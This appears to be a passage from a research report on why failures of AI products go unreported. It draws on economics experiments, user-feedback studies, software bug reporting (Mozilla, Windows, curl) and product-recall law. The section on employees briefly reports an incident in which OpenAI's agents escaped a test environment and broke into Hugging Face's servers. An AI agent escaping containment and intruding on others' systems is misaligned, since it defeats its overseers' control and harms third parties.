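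Hirschman thought that people who can easily leave a company are less willing to complain, but that their complaints are more effective because the company knows they could leave. He couldn't settle whether competition would produce more complaints or fewer. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a model in which competition produces fewer. Complaining takes the customer a little effort, the company can offer something in return, and the customer leaves if it doesn't. The company will make the offer only if the customer's future purchases are worth more than the offer costs. With less competition, profit margins are higher, so each customer is worth more and a complaint is more likely to get an offer.

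They tested the model on several million tweets to or about seven US airlines. People tweeted more on days when an airline's flights from their city ran late, and the increase was larger where the airline dominated the local airport. Tweets are only one kind of complaint, but the comparison is careful because it follows the same airline in the same city from day to day.

By this reasoning, a hospital that has built an AI scribe into its records system should complain more than someone using a free chatbot, who can leave easily and brings in little money. Complaining and leaving can also happen together. When Claude Code got worse in 2026, some customers sent Anthropic reproducible examples and others cancelled.

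### The volunteer's dilemma

Users who stay may still leave the reporting to someone else. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game in which each of N people gains U if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses K, which is less than U. Everyone would prefer someone else to act, but would rather act than have nobody do it.

If all of them behave alike, each reports with a probability p at which reporting and staying silent are equally good. Reporting gives U − K for certain. Staying silent gives U unless all of the other N − 1 people stay silent too:

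**U − K = U × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]**

Solving for p, and then for the chance that all N people stay silent, gives:

**p = 1 − (K/U)^(1/(N−1))**

**chance that nobody reports = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))**

The table assumes that reporting costs a tenth of what a fix is worth to each user.

| Users who notice the failure | Chance that each reports | Expected number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
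| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 | Just under 10% |

In this model, as the number of users grows, the chance that nobody reports a failure levels off at 10% and the average number of reports levels off at about 2.3. A thousand users send about as many reports as ten do, so a developer can't tell from the number of reports whether a failure affects many users or few.

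These users gain nothing on average from free-riding, since each expects U − K, the same as from always reporting. If 100 users could agree on the best common rule, each would report with a probability of 6.7%, and the chance of silence would fall to about 0.1%. Diekmann considered such "superrationality" as a way out of the dilemma but pointed out that it isn't an equilibrium. Any one user would do better by leaving the reporting to the other 99.

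The model assumes that reporting is an equal burden for all users, and that they can't see one another's reports and care only about their own gain. It also assumes that one report is certain to bring a fix, which is the least realistic assumption for AI products. If a report had only a 5% chance of success in the example above, reporting wouldn't be worthwhile even for someone who knew that nobody else had noticed the failure. People would then stay silent because of the poor odds, and making the group smaller would not help.

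### Experiments on volunteering

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found in the laboratory that each person was less likely to volunteer in a larger group, as the model predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, which contradicts the model. Adding some randomness to people's choices could account for this. *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* (2021) similarly found that people who needed help got it sooner and more often in larger groups, which fits a mixture of selfish and altruistic bystanders.

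In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) tried to measure how many people would rather help than leave it to someone else. All but one member of each group received $10, and a volunteer could give up $1 or $4 to help the one who hadn't. Only the first volunteer paid, so those who volunteered at the first possible instant presumably wanted to be the one who helped. Between 15% and 36% of participants did so, depending on the cost and on whether the researchers announced the helpers' names. Another 17% to 42% refused to help even when nobody else could.

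A field experiment by Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, is closer to reporting an AI failure. They hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate user comments for hate speech, then asked for volunteers to rate 30 more. If at least one team member volunteered, everyone on the team earned €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, although about 93% could recall their team's size. Workers who thought someone else would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of free-riding.

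The workers knew that their ratings had a use. When the researchers ran a version in which the extra work served no purpose beyond the money, team size did affect volunteering. Public spirit may therefore matter more than group size, at least when someone asks directly. But chatbot users who find a fault usually have to decide to report it without being asked.

When only a small share of people report the failures they notice, a failure that many users of a popular product notice will probably still be reported, but a rare one may not be. If 0.5% of the people who notice a failure report it, as in the earlier invented example, and each decides independently, a failure that 1,000 people notice has less than a 1% chance of going unreported. That chance rises to 61% if 100 people notice the failure, and to about 98% if only five doctors in a clinic do.

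### How often users give feedback

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined how 372 Google programmers used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers could rate any answer with a thumbs up or down, but did so for only about 200 of some 36,000 turns. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a higher rate in a small hospital pilot, where users rated 47 of 815 answers. The table also includes two medical tools described earlier.

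| Product | Kind of feedback | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns |
| AI scribe in a US hospital system | Typed comment | 0.93% of consultations |
| Language model in health records | Thumbs up or down | 5.8% of answers |
| Primary care advice tool | Thumbs up or down | 12.5% of answers |

These figures include praise, so the rates for reports of failure are lower. People respond more when someone asks them. In *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, 38.1% of the 244 clinicians who had used an AI tool completed a survey about it. But a survey gathers general opinions. Developers need to know about specific failures, and checking individual outputs is more work. Taylor and colleagues report that the 31 doctors in the Davis pilot evaluated only 4.7% of their 7,545 notes, even with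 a survey designed for the purpose.

Users get annoyed much more often than they give feedback. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of the programmers' messages and found that about 7% of turns, or roughly 2,500, were negative. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs down for answers that annoyed someone, more than 90% of such answers would have gone unrated. Programmers whose messages were more negative were also slightly less likely to use the assistant the following month (a correlation of 0.15).

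Ratings can make users seem happier than they are. About three quarters of ratings in Claude's feedback data for October and November 2024 were thumbs up, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which warns that the raters are self-selected. By contrast, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' later messages in chatbot conversations often contained negative feedback and seldom praise. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users who had just talked to a chatbot gave many perfect scores but expressed more dissatisfaction when interviewed about the same conversation.

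Anger seems to make people give more detail. In the health records pilot, 13 of the 18 written comments came with a negative rating, and users gave a reason for 16 of their 22 negative ratings. The most common reason, chosen six times, was that the answer had left something out. Doctors can evidently notice some omissions, but we can't tell from six cases how many they missed.

A few people may supply most of the reports. One doctor wrote roughly a third of the comments on the hospital scribe. A fault that affects that doctor's specialty is much more likely to reach the developer than the same fault in another specialty.

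Many users who are willing to help don't know how. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies four barriers to good feedback. Roughly, users may not know what the system has understood (common ground), be unable to check its answer (verifiability), struggle to describe what is wrong (communication), or leave out details needed to fix it (informativeness). Users gave better feedback when the researchers built in prompts and other support to address these problems. A better form can therefore raise the share of usable reports as well as make reports easier to write.

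### What deployers risk by reporting

A clinic has reason to complain to the developer because it has more to gain from a fix than any one of its doctors. The scribe's failures affect the clinic whichever doctor is using it. The clinic may also find it hard to stop using the scribe after training its staff and connecting the scribe to its records, which gives it another reason to complain.

But a written complaint also shows that the clinic knew about the problem. If a patient later has an allergic reaction, the family's lawyer may ask why the clinic kept using the scribe. A public complaint could alarm patients, and the clinic may worry that sharing the developer's outputs or test results would breach its contract. These risks are greater when the failure is more serious, so a clinic could easily report a badly formatted note and keep quiet about a missing allergy. A private call to the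 developer avoids some of the risk, but other clinics with the same scribe learn nothing from it.

Small deployers also have less influence over developers. If the developer is unlikely to change its product for a practice with three doctors, the practice gains little by reporting and still takes the legal risk.

### What developers gain and fear

Developers have a good reason to want private reports, since they can't fix failures they don't know about. Public reports can give them the same information but also reduce sales. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had asked users to look for bias and other harmful behaviour in AI products. Eleven of them also helped design a form for users' reports and two processes for collecting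 them, one led by the company and one by users.

Most of them had turned to users because their own teams missed things. One, who worked on translation and language tools, had no colleagues who spoke some of the languages involved. Five also wanted evidence to persuade their companies, because a direct quotation from an unhappy user could convince a manager when a chart had not. Three did this work on their own initiative, though it was not part of their jobs.

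Six of the 12 worried about bad publicity. One described users who searched for the worst output they could get and turned it into a social media story instead of reporting it. Another looked at the planned report form and said it "would be extremely useful if it only goes to us". Company leaders also feared showing competitors where their models were weak.

A company may not act on a report sent privately. Eight participants expected their companies to prioritize some users' reports over others'. A product lead predicted that a complaint from a large group at a major research institute would come before one from a single community college user, and attributed this to users' "yelling power". Another participant said that business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside a product's target audience.

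Companies' preference for numbers makes this worse. A product manager told one researcher, who had "a complex story" from users but no percentage, that the story was "distracting and counterproductive". Yet when reviewers look for offensive outputs, a lone dissenter may be the only one who recognises the offence. The same researcher also described a vicious circle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving research with a new community, but the company had none because it had never counted those people as users.

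All 12 participants worked in the US, most of them at large companies, and Deng and colleagues describe them as passionate about fixing harmful behaviour. Companies without such staff probably respond less well. The interviews also predate most of today's chatbots and agents, but the conflict between learning about failures and avoiding publicity for them remains. Reading users' moods from their messages, as Google's researchers did, reduces that conflict because a company can learn about failures without outsiders finding out.

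### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

An AI company's staff can see failures that customers can't, such as a hidden objective found in testing or a monitoring system that doesn't work. But they depend on the company for their pay, and outsiders often can't judge their claims without seeing confidential material. How risky it seems to report a failure therefore depends heavily on how they expect their employer to react.

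In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain in detail what the researchers had done.

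The three researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, made public in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

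Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company can have good reasons to restrict what staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But if colleagues can't tell which messages led to the dismissals, they may avoid sending permitted ones too. The three researchers said they feared the company's communication about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

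The law protects some of these reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, so a message to a private evaluator such as METR would not clearly qualify. An AI scribe's omission of allergies from a patient's notes would also fall far below the act's threshold for catastrophe. General whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many AI failures break no law.

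### Payment, anonymity, replies and penalties

Paying people makes them more likely to contribute, at least for a simple task. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that offering workers €0.90 for a second round of ratings raised the share who accepted from 27.1% to 68.4% when each worker's pay depended only on their own choice. With a team bonus, which a worker could collect without doing anything, 53.1% accepted. A developer that wants reports should therefore pay the person who sends one instead of promising a benefit to all users.

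Paying for reports can also attract bad ones, a familiar problem in software bug bounties. If payment doubles the number of reports but halves the share that are usable, the developer gets no more usable reports and has twice as many to sort. Paying only for good reports requires a definition of "good". One team that Deng and colleagues interviewed discussed paying for the amount and quality of feedback, but dropped the idea when it couldn't define either.

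Public credit is a cheaper incentive. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, announcing the helpers' names raised the share of people who wanted to be the one to help from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4. The 14-point increase is borderline statistically significant, and the 4-point increase could easily be due to chance. One company in the interviews gave its best reviewers stars and ranked them on a leaderboard, which may favor people who enjoy competing over people who have seen a serious failure.

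Anonymity weakens pride as a reason to report, because nobody can thank an anonymous reporter. That loss matters little to an employee who might be fired for reporting. Anonymity also makes triage harder unless the developer can ask questions without learning who sent the report. In a small team, the details of a report may be enough to identify the person who sent it, so a promise of anonymity can give false reassurance.

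Replies may encourage people to report again. Gans and colleagues found that Twitter users were more likely to tweet at an airline again if it had answered their complaint. Selection may explain part of this, since airlines were more likely to answer their most valuable customers, who may complain more anyway. A reply that describes what changed gives the user a reason to think the next report will matter. An automatic thank-you message could also keep people reporting, at least until they realize the developer is ignoring their reports.

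Deng and colleagues suggest addressing the fear of publicity with a rule from software security, which gives the company a set period to fix a problem privately before the reporter may publish it. This gives users some power over a company that does nothing, and gives the company a reason to prefer a private report. They did not test the rule with AI products, where correcting a bias by retraining a model may take much longer than fixing a coding mistake.

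Penalties for silence make sense for companies but hardly for ordinary users. Regulators already penalize manufacturers that hide dangerous products. To deter concealment, a fine has to be large enough to make up for the chance of never being caught. Suppose admitting a failure would cost a company $500,000 in lost sales, while hiding it carries a 10% risk of discovery, which would bring the same lost sales plus a fine. Hiding the failure is then cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $4.5 million.

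A large fine can also discourage companies from looking for failures. If the duty to report begins only when a company knows about a failure, a clinic that never checks its notes against recordings has nothing to report, and a developer can avoid the duty by running fewer tests. A rule that required some checking would prevent this, but a company afraid of the fine might then report every trivial error, making serious ones, such as an allergy missing from a note, harder to find.

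## Evidence from software bug reports

Long before chatbots, software developers had to find the serious faults among thousands of reports from strangers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let anyone file a report. Microsoft had computers generate reports automatically. The small team behind curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and televisions, has spent much of 2025 and 2026 sorting through reports that people wrote with AI. All three have published accounts of what happened to the reports.

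### Reports from Firefox users

Ko and Chilana (2010), in *User feedback in software evolution*, analysed 496,766 Mozilla bug reports from a 15-year period. Contributions to the reports came from 152,877 email addresses, 64% of which appeared on only one report. About 2% of the addresses belonged to developers who took on repairs, 18% to people who only commented, and the other 80% to occasional reporters, most of whom weren't developers and contributed once.

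Occasional reporters filed 54% of all reports, but Mozilla fixed only 13% of the faults they reported. It fixed most of the faults that developers reported.

| Main outcomes of occasional reporters' reports | Share | What the researchers found in a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 13% | Short exchanges, usually with a repair soon after the report |
| Duplicate | 42% | Common faults that someone had already reported |
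| Incomplete, invalid or not reproducible | 38% | A third concerned faults that a newer version had already fixed; two thirds came from unusual settings on the reporter's computer |
| Declined | 3% | Requests for features that few people would use |

Many of these reports were accurate but late. Of the duplicates, 73% matched a fault that Mozilla fixed, and in 66% of those cases someone had attached a patch before the duplicate arrived. These late duplicates made up about 20% of all reports from occasional reporters. Adding reports of faults that a newer version had already fixed brings the total to roughly a third. The reporters couldn't easily tell that a fix already existed. The site asked them to search for an existing report first, but a person who sees a menu close unexpectedly may not guess the words a programmer used for the same fault.

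Ko and Chilana concluded that bug reporters understood little about how developers decide what to fix, so the reporters left out necessary details and asked for things that suited only themselves. Some also resented the work of reporting. One nursing student asked the developers, "Do you do your own x-rays before going to the doctor?" after spending a long time isolating the messages that triggered an error.

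About 8,000 people, or 6% of the occasional reporters, filed half of the fixed reports, apparently meaning half of those from occasional reporters. They were most active before a release and had learned over several years to write good reports. Ko and Chilana compare them to the beta testers that companies recruit to try unfinished products. In their view, technical support should have handled most of what the other occasional reporters sent.

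The other reports were more useful than the 13% figure suggests. Developers sometimes acted on a complaint because they had received several duplicates of it, and the duplicates took little effort to sort. In a sample of 100, developers had marked 88 as duplicates on the day they arrived.

### What developers need and what users send

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg, Just and colleagues, 2008) surveyed developers and reporters from three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. The survey received 466 responses, of which 345 were consistent and were kept. Developers ticked the items they had used when fixing bugs, then chose the three that helped most. Reporters ticked the items they had supplied, then chose the three that were hardest to provide.

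| Item in the report | Developers who had used it and ranked it in their top three | Reporters who had supplied it and ranked it among the hardest three |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the chain of functions running when the program failed) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case (a small example that triggers the fault) | 51% | 75% |
| What the program did | 33% | 2% |
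| What it should have done | 22% | 3% |

The researchers then ranked the items by how much they helped developers and by how often reporters supplied them. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.035. However, reporters' beliefs about what developers needed closely matched what developers did need, with a correlation of 0.839. Reporters knew what to send but found it hard to produce, so a tool that collects the stack trace for them would probably achieve more than telling them to write better reports.

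Every reporter in the survey had filed at least 25 reports. Someone reporting a fault for the first time probably knows less about what developers need.

The difficult items in a report may be different for AI failures. A chatbot's developer often has the whole conversation, which contains most of the steps to reproduce the fault, but it lacks a reliable account of what the system should have done. Software developers seldom ranked that information as most helpful, and reporters found it easy to give. When an AI scribe omits a penicillin allergy, for example, the doctor can say in one line what the note should have included.

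### Windows Error Reporting

Microsoft had Windows produce bug reports automatically, which removed most of the work of writing them. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes ten years of the system, which by then ran on about a billion computers.

1. When a program crashes, or ignores the user for five seconds, Windows prepares a report and asks for permission to send it. The default answer is no.
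2. With permission, the computer sends a short label. It consists mainly of the program's name and version and the exact place in the code where it failed.
3. Microsoft's server puts the report in a "bucket" with others that probably have the same cause. If it later receives more data, it can regroup the reports using some 500 rules.
4. If programmers need more evidence, the server asks the next computers that send the same label for it. They might supply a copy of the program's memory or a log file. In more than 90% of cases the server already has enough, and the exchange ends with the label.
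5. If a fix exists, the server sends the user a link to it. About 47% of crashes in the core of Windows led to a software update in this way.

Before releasing Windows Vista, Microsoft's programmers found and fixed more than 100,000 bugs with tools that check code automatically. Error reports from test users then led them to over 5,000 more that the tools had missed and that people were running into. Some bugs in older products had remained for more than five years because they occurred too rarely for anyone to isolate in a laboratory.

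Glerum and colleagues also found that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug from an automatic report as one that a person reported directly. They say this is because automatic reports record the program's internal state, while people describe symptoms. That is probably part of the reason. Another may be that a crash is almost always a fault, whereas people also report matters of taste, as many Firefox users did.

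Large numbers of reports can reveal causes that no single report shows. When crashes seemed to come from a trusted part of Windows, programmers found that 96% of the affected computers had the same driver from an outside company, a far higher share than among computers in general. The company then found the bug in its own code. In another case, a processor maker knew about a fault but did not know how common it was until it saw Microsoft's figures.

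The grouping was imperfect even when reports included an exact code location. Up to 37% of error reports from a test version of PowerPoint may have gone into the wrong bucket, mostly because reports of the same bug were split across several buckets. The share of reports users sent also depended on how they gave consent. They sent an estimated 40% to 50% on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on Vista, which let them agree once to send all future reports.

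### The end of curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the security flaws they find. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, estimates that only about 15% of the security reports submitted to the project in 2024 described a confirmed vulnerability, even before AI-written reports became common, so the team had to examine six or seven reports for each one.

Junk reports became much more frequent during 2025, and many of them described flaws that an AI model had invented. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg added a question about AI use to the form, but people answered it honestly for only three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them publicly worked a little. The team stopped the bounty at the end of January 2026.

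AI was also finding real flaws by then. In August 2025, a Google team that uses an AI agent reported a genuine vulnerability in curl. Two researchers then sent long lists from AI code analysers. In a weekly email on 17 October 2025, Stenberg counted 809 suspected problems on these lists, about 15% of which led to fixes. He thought highly of the lists, and the team often learned something even from the items it dismissed. Unlike the junk reports, the lists came from researchers who knew the tools and kept working with the team afterwards.

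Ending the payments did not reduce reports. From March 2026, reports came faster than ever, and almost none described invented flaws. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15% or 16%, and many of the others described real bugs that did not affect security. By May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend.

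The improvement can't be credited to the end of the bounty, because AI models were getting better at the same time. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, an October 2026 post by Anthropic, reports that language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities on one benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But curl's experience shows that people will send security reports without payment. Some may want the credit. One reporter asked MITRE, which settles disputes about the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to include a minor curl bug. After more than four months, MITRE agreed with curl that the bug didn't qualify.

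Accurate reports take more work than junk ones. For each one, the team has to confirm the flaw, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on this, and his wife became worried about his hours. He rejected the suggestion that the project ignore AI-written reports, because a real vulnerability endangers users no matter how it was found.

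In July 2026, the team accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Since 26 October, Stenberg explains, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others can help assess and fix them. Criminals can read those reports too, but over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Many of the newer submissions describe strange combinations of options that hardly anyone would use. An AI model can try such combinations endlessly, while ordinary users mostly report what has gone wrong for them.

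### More flaws than fixes

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Its public dashboard gives totals for the flaws it reports to open-source projects. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved the May figures, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
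|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. Between the two dates, the totals grew by an average of about 21 reports and three patches a day. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The gap partly reflects how recent many of the reports are, since patches always lag behind reports.

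Anthropic's own queue is longer. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. That percentage includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers may decline to fix, so it is less impressive than it looks. The company also found that many of its reports duplicated its own earlier ones, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

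The security company VulnCheck was harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger and compared them with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers and to Anthropic, because nobody had yet told the maintainers about most of those findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against the dashboard and found it partly justified and partly based on a misreading.

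VulnCheck's point about unreviewed reports is stronger. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends findings to projects that have signed up, and the curl project had decided that 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Yet the scanner also found one of the worst flaws found in curl in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. A team that stopped reading the scanner's reports because it had rejected most of them would have missed that flaw.

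The equation for usable reports, given earlier, stops when a report reaches the developer. For a fault to disappear, someone also has to repair it:

**faults corrected ≤ the smaller of (distinct faults in usable reports, faults the developer has time to repair)**

A chatbot that gets one usable report a day is limited by the supply of reports, but curl is now limited by how many its maintainers can handle, so better reporting tools would only lengthen its queue. AI can write repairs as well as reports, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models of mid-2026 seldom fixed a complex vulnerability completely without changing what the program did. They tested only six difficult vulnerabilities, and newer models may do better. For now, a skilled person still has to check each repair.

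### Why a wrong answer is harder to report than a crash

Microsoft's system starts with a crash, which Windows can detect without the user's help. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the program keeps running normally and, as Potts and Sudhof found, users usually give no sign of a problem. Microsoft's method should work with few changes for AI failures that software can detect, such as an agent's command that returns an error or generated code that won't run.

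The crash also supplies the label used to group reports into buckets. The exact position in the code was by far the most useful part of that label, accounting for 68% of buckets in a sample of 300 million reports. Language model errors have no equivalent position, because the model uses largely the same network to produce good and bad answers. One cause can produce errors that look quite different. Several causes can also produce the same kind of error. For example, an allergy may be missing from one note because of the speech recogniser and from the next because of the drafting model.

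Grouping reports incorrectly can distort a developer's priorities. Suppose 1,000 people report the same fault, but the developer sorts their reports into 20 groups of 50 because the wording differs. Each group then ranks below a fault with 200 reports, although the first fault affects five times as many people. Putting two faults in one group does less harm. Glerum and colleagues point out that once programmers fix one fault, reports of the other keep arriving and become easier to see.

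Privacy is a bigger obstacle to reporting AI failures than to reporting software bugs. Most Windows reports contain only a label and no customer data, whereas the evidence of an AI's wrong answer is usually the conversation itself. For the scribe, that is a recording of a patient talking to a doctor. Anthropic's engineers had this problem in 2025, when privacy controls limited which conversations they could open.

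Counts of AI complaints are also less informative than counts of crash reports. A computer that has permission reports every crash, so the number of reports grouped under a bug roughly reflects how many crashes it causes. People who rate chatbot answers choose when to do so. In the volunteer's dilemma, a model in which each person would rather someone else report the problem, a thousand users send about as many reports as ten.

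Many of Mozilla's wasted reports came from people using old versions of Firefox. The developer of an online AI service can avoid this problem by replacing the model for everyone at once. The developer can then check whether complaints fall, as Microsoft did after each update. Retraining a model can also change its other behaviour, so the developer would have to watch for new complaints.

AI-written security reports became useful to curl partly because they now often include a program that triggers the flaw, which the team can run. But to check a complaint that an AI scribe left out an allergy, someone has to listen to the recording or ask the patient. If people start using AI to write complaints about AI products, the invented ones may therefore be harder to weed out than the invented bug reports curl received.

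### What could replace the crash label

An AI product could build a label from the user's correction. When the doctor types the allergy back into the draft, the scribe can record what kind of change she made and where, without copying the words. It can also check whether the allergy appears in the transcript. The table shows a possible label for the missing penicillin allergy.

| Part of the label | Value in this case | What it helps to separate |
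|---|---|---|
| Versions and server | Version numbers of the scribe and its models; server group | New faults from old ones, and faulty servers from faulty models |
| Place in the note | Allergy section | Dangerous errors from trivial ones |
| Kind of change | Doctor added a fact | Omissions from inventions and changes of style |
| Fact present in the transcript? | No | Speech recognition faults from drafting faults |

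None of these values identifies the patient or the drug. The developer could count the labels first and then, as Microsoft does, ask for fuller evidence in only a few cases from a large group. If a fact is missing from the transcript, the speech recogniser may have missed it, or the doctor may have added something that nobody said aloud. A recording would show which happened, if the patient and the clinic agreed to share it.

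In the invented example at the start, people noticed 2,000 failures a day and reported ten. If every correction produced a label, and users allowed the product to send 70% of them, the developer would receive 1,400. Many other labels would come from changes of style, and the developer would have to filter those out. The 8,000 failures that nobody noticed would still produce no labels.

Chatbot users rarely edit an answer, so the developer needs other signals, such as a repeated question, an angry reply or a reversed action. A language model could read the conversation and label the task, the kind of error and the apparent cause. OpenAI already does part of this when its models review conversations for worsening moods. In its search for goblins, OpenAI looked for what the affected responses had in common, the same reasoning Microsoft used in its search for the faulty driver.

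Similar complaints may not share a cause, but a developer can test whether they do. Microsoft's programmers tested one theory about a fault against 10,000 copies of computer memory. An AI developer could take 20 conversations from a group of similar complaints, make the same change to each and run them again several times, as CHIVE does with single prompts. If the failure disappears from 18 of them, they probably share a cause, but if it disappears from only four, the group probably contains several faults that look alike.

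Finding failures that leave no trace in an edit, a log or a user's mood will still depend on people who know what to look for. Mozilla's 8,000 successful reporters took years to acquire that skill, and most newcomers gave up after one report. A hospital that uses an AI scribe could train a few doctors in each specialty to compare notes with recordings and write reports that the developer can use. Those doctors would need protected time to do this work.

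## Evidence from consumer product recalls

Mozilla and the curl team could decide which reports to act on. Companies that sell cars, toys or medical devices in the United States have less freedom, because the law requires them to tell a regulator about dangerous faults, and the regulator can press for a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer repairs, replaces or withdraws a product it has already sold, or refunds the buyers. Recall records show what legal force adds to a reporting channel, and how a deadly fault can still go unrepaired for ten years.

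### From complaint to recall

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household products. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell it about a product that has a defect and could create a substantial risk of injury, that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or that breaks a safety rule. They must report within 24 hours of obtaining the information, according to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*. A company that is truly uncertain may first take a reasonable time to investigate, but CPSC staff advise, "when in doubt, report."

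The duty to report falls on companies because they tend to know about safety problems first. A CPSC handbook reproduced by Justia says firms often learn of them long before the Commission does. But each company has to judge whether it has a reportable defect, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) noted that neither the statute nor CPSC's regulations gave an objective standard for this.

Consumers can also report a product on SaferProducts.gov. CPSC has five business days to send a qualifying report to the manufacturer, which then has ten to comment or object. CPSC publishes the report in a searchable public database whether or not the manufacturer responds. A report can qualify by describing a risk of injury, even if nobody was hurt. By that standard, a public register of AI failures would include a missing allergy that a doctor restored before it caused harm.

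Cars have their own regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A complaint about a car takes roughly this path:

1. The driver describes the problem online, by phone or by post. NHTSA publishes every complaint on its website.
2. Staff screen the complaints and pass some on for analysis of how severe the hazard is, how likely it is and how many vehicles have it.
3. NHTSA may open an investigation. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* sets a target of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis.
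4. Once the manufacturer knows of a safety defect, it has five days to notify NHTSA. It must then write to the owners within 60 days and fix the fault free of charge.

Manufacturers also send NHTSA "early warning" data every quarter, including counts of complaints and warranty claims, and details of every claim of death or injury. The Office of Inspector General at NHTSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation (DOT), audited how the agency used all this information. Its report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), describes a system that depended on very few people. One employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day, decided on each within seconds, and set aside about 90% of them.

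The early-warning data had other weaknesses. Manufacturers had to sort their reports into 24 categories, although an average car may have more than 15,000 components. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records and relied on what its director of investigations called the "honor system". Staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

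### Who starts recalls

Manufacturers start most vehicle recalls. In its annual recall report, NHTSA (2026) separates the recalls it influenced from the rest.

| Year of recall | All recalls | Recalls NHTSA influenced | Their share of all recalled vehicles and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 36 (4%) | 22% |
| 2024 | 1,073 | 47 (4%) | 27% |
| 2025 | 997 | 123 (12%) | 50% |
| 2005–2025 | 16,931 | 2,301 (14%) | 44% |

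The recalls that NHTSA influenced in 2025 covered an average of about 128,000 vehicles or items each, compared with about 18,000 for the others. This may be because manufacturers are more willing to volunteer cheap recalls than expensive ones, though an agency with few investigators also has good reason to focus on faults that affect many people.

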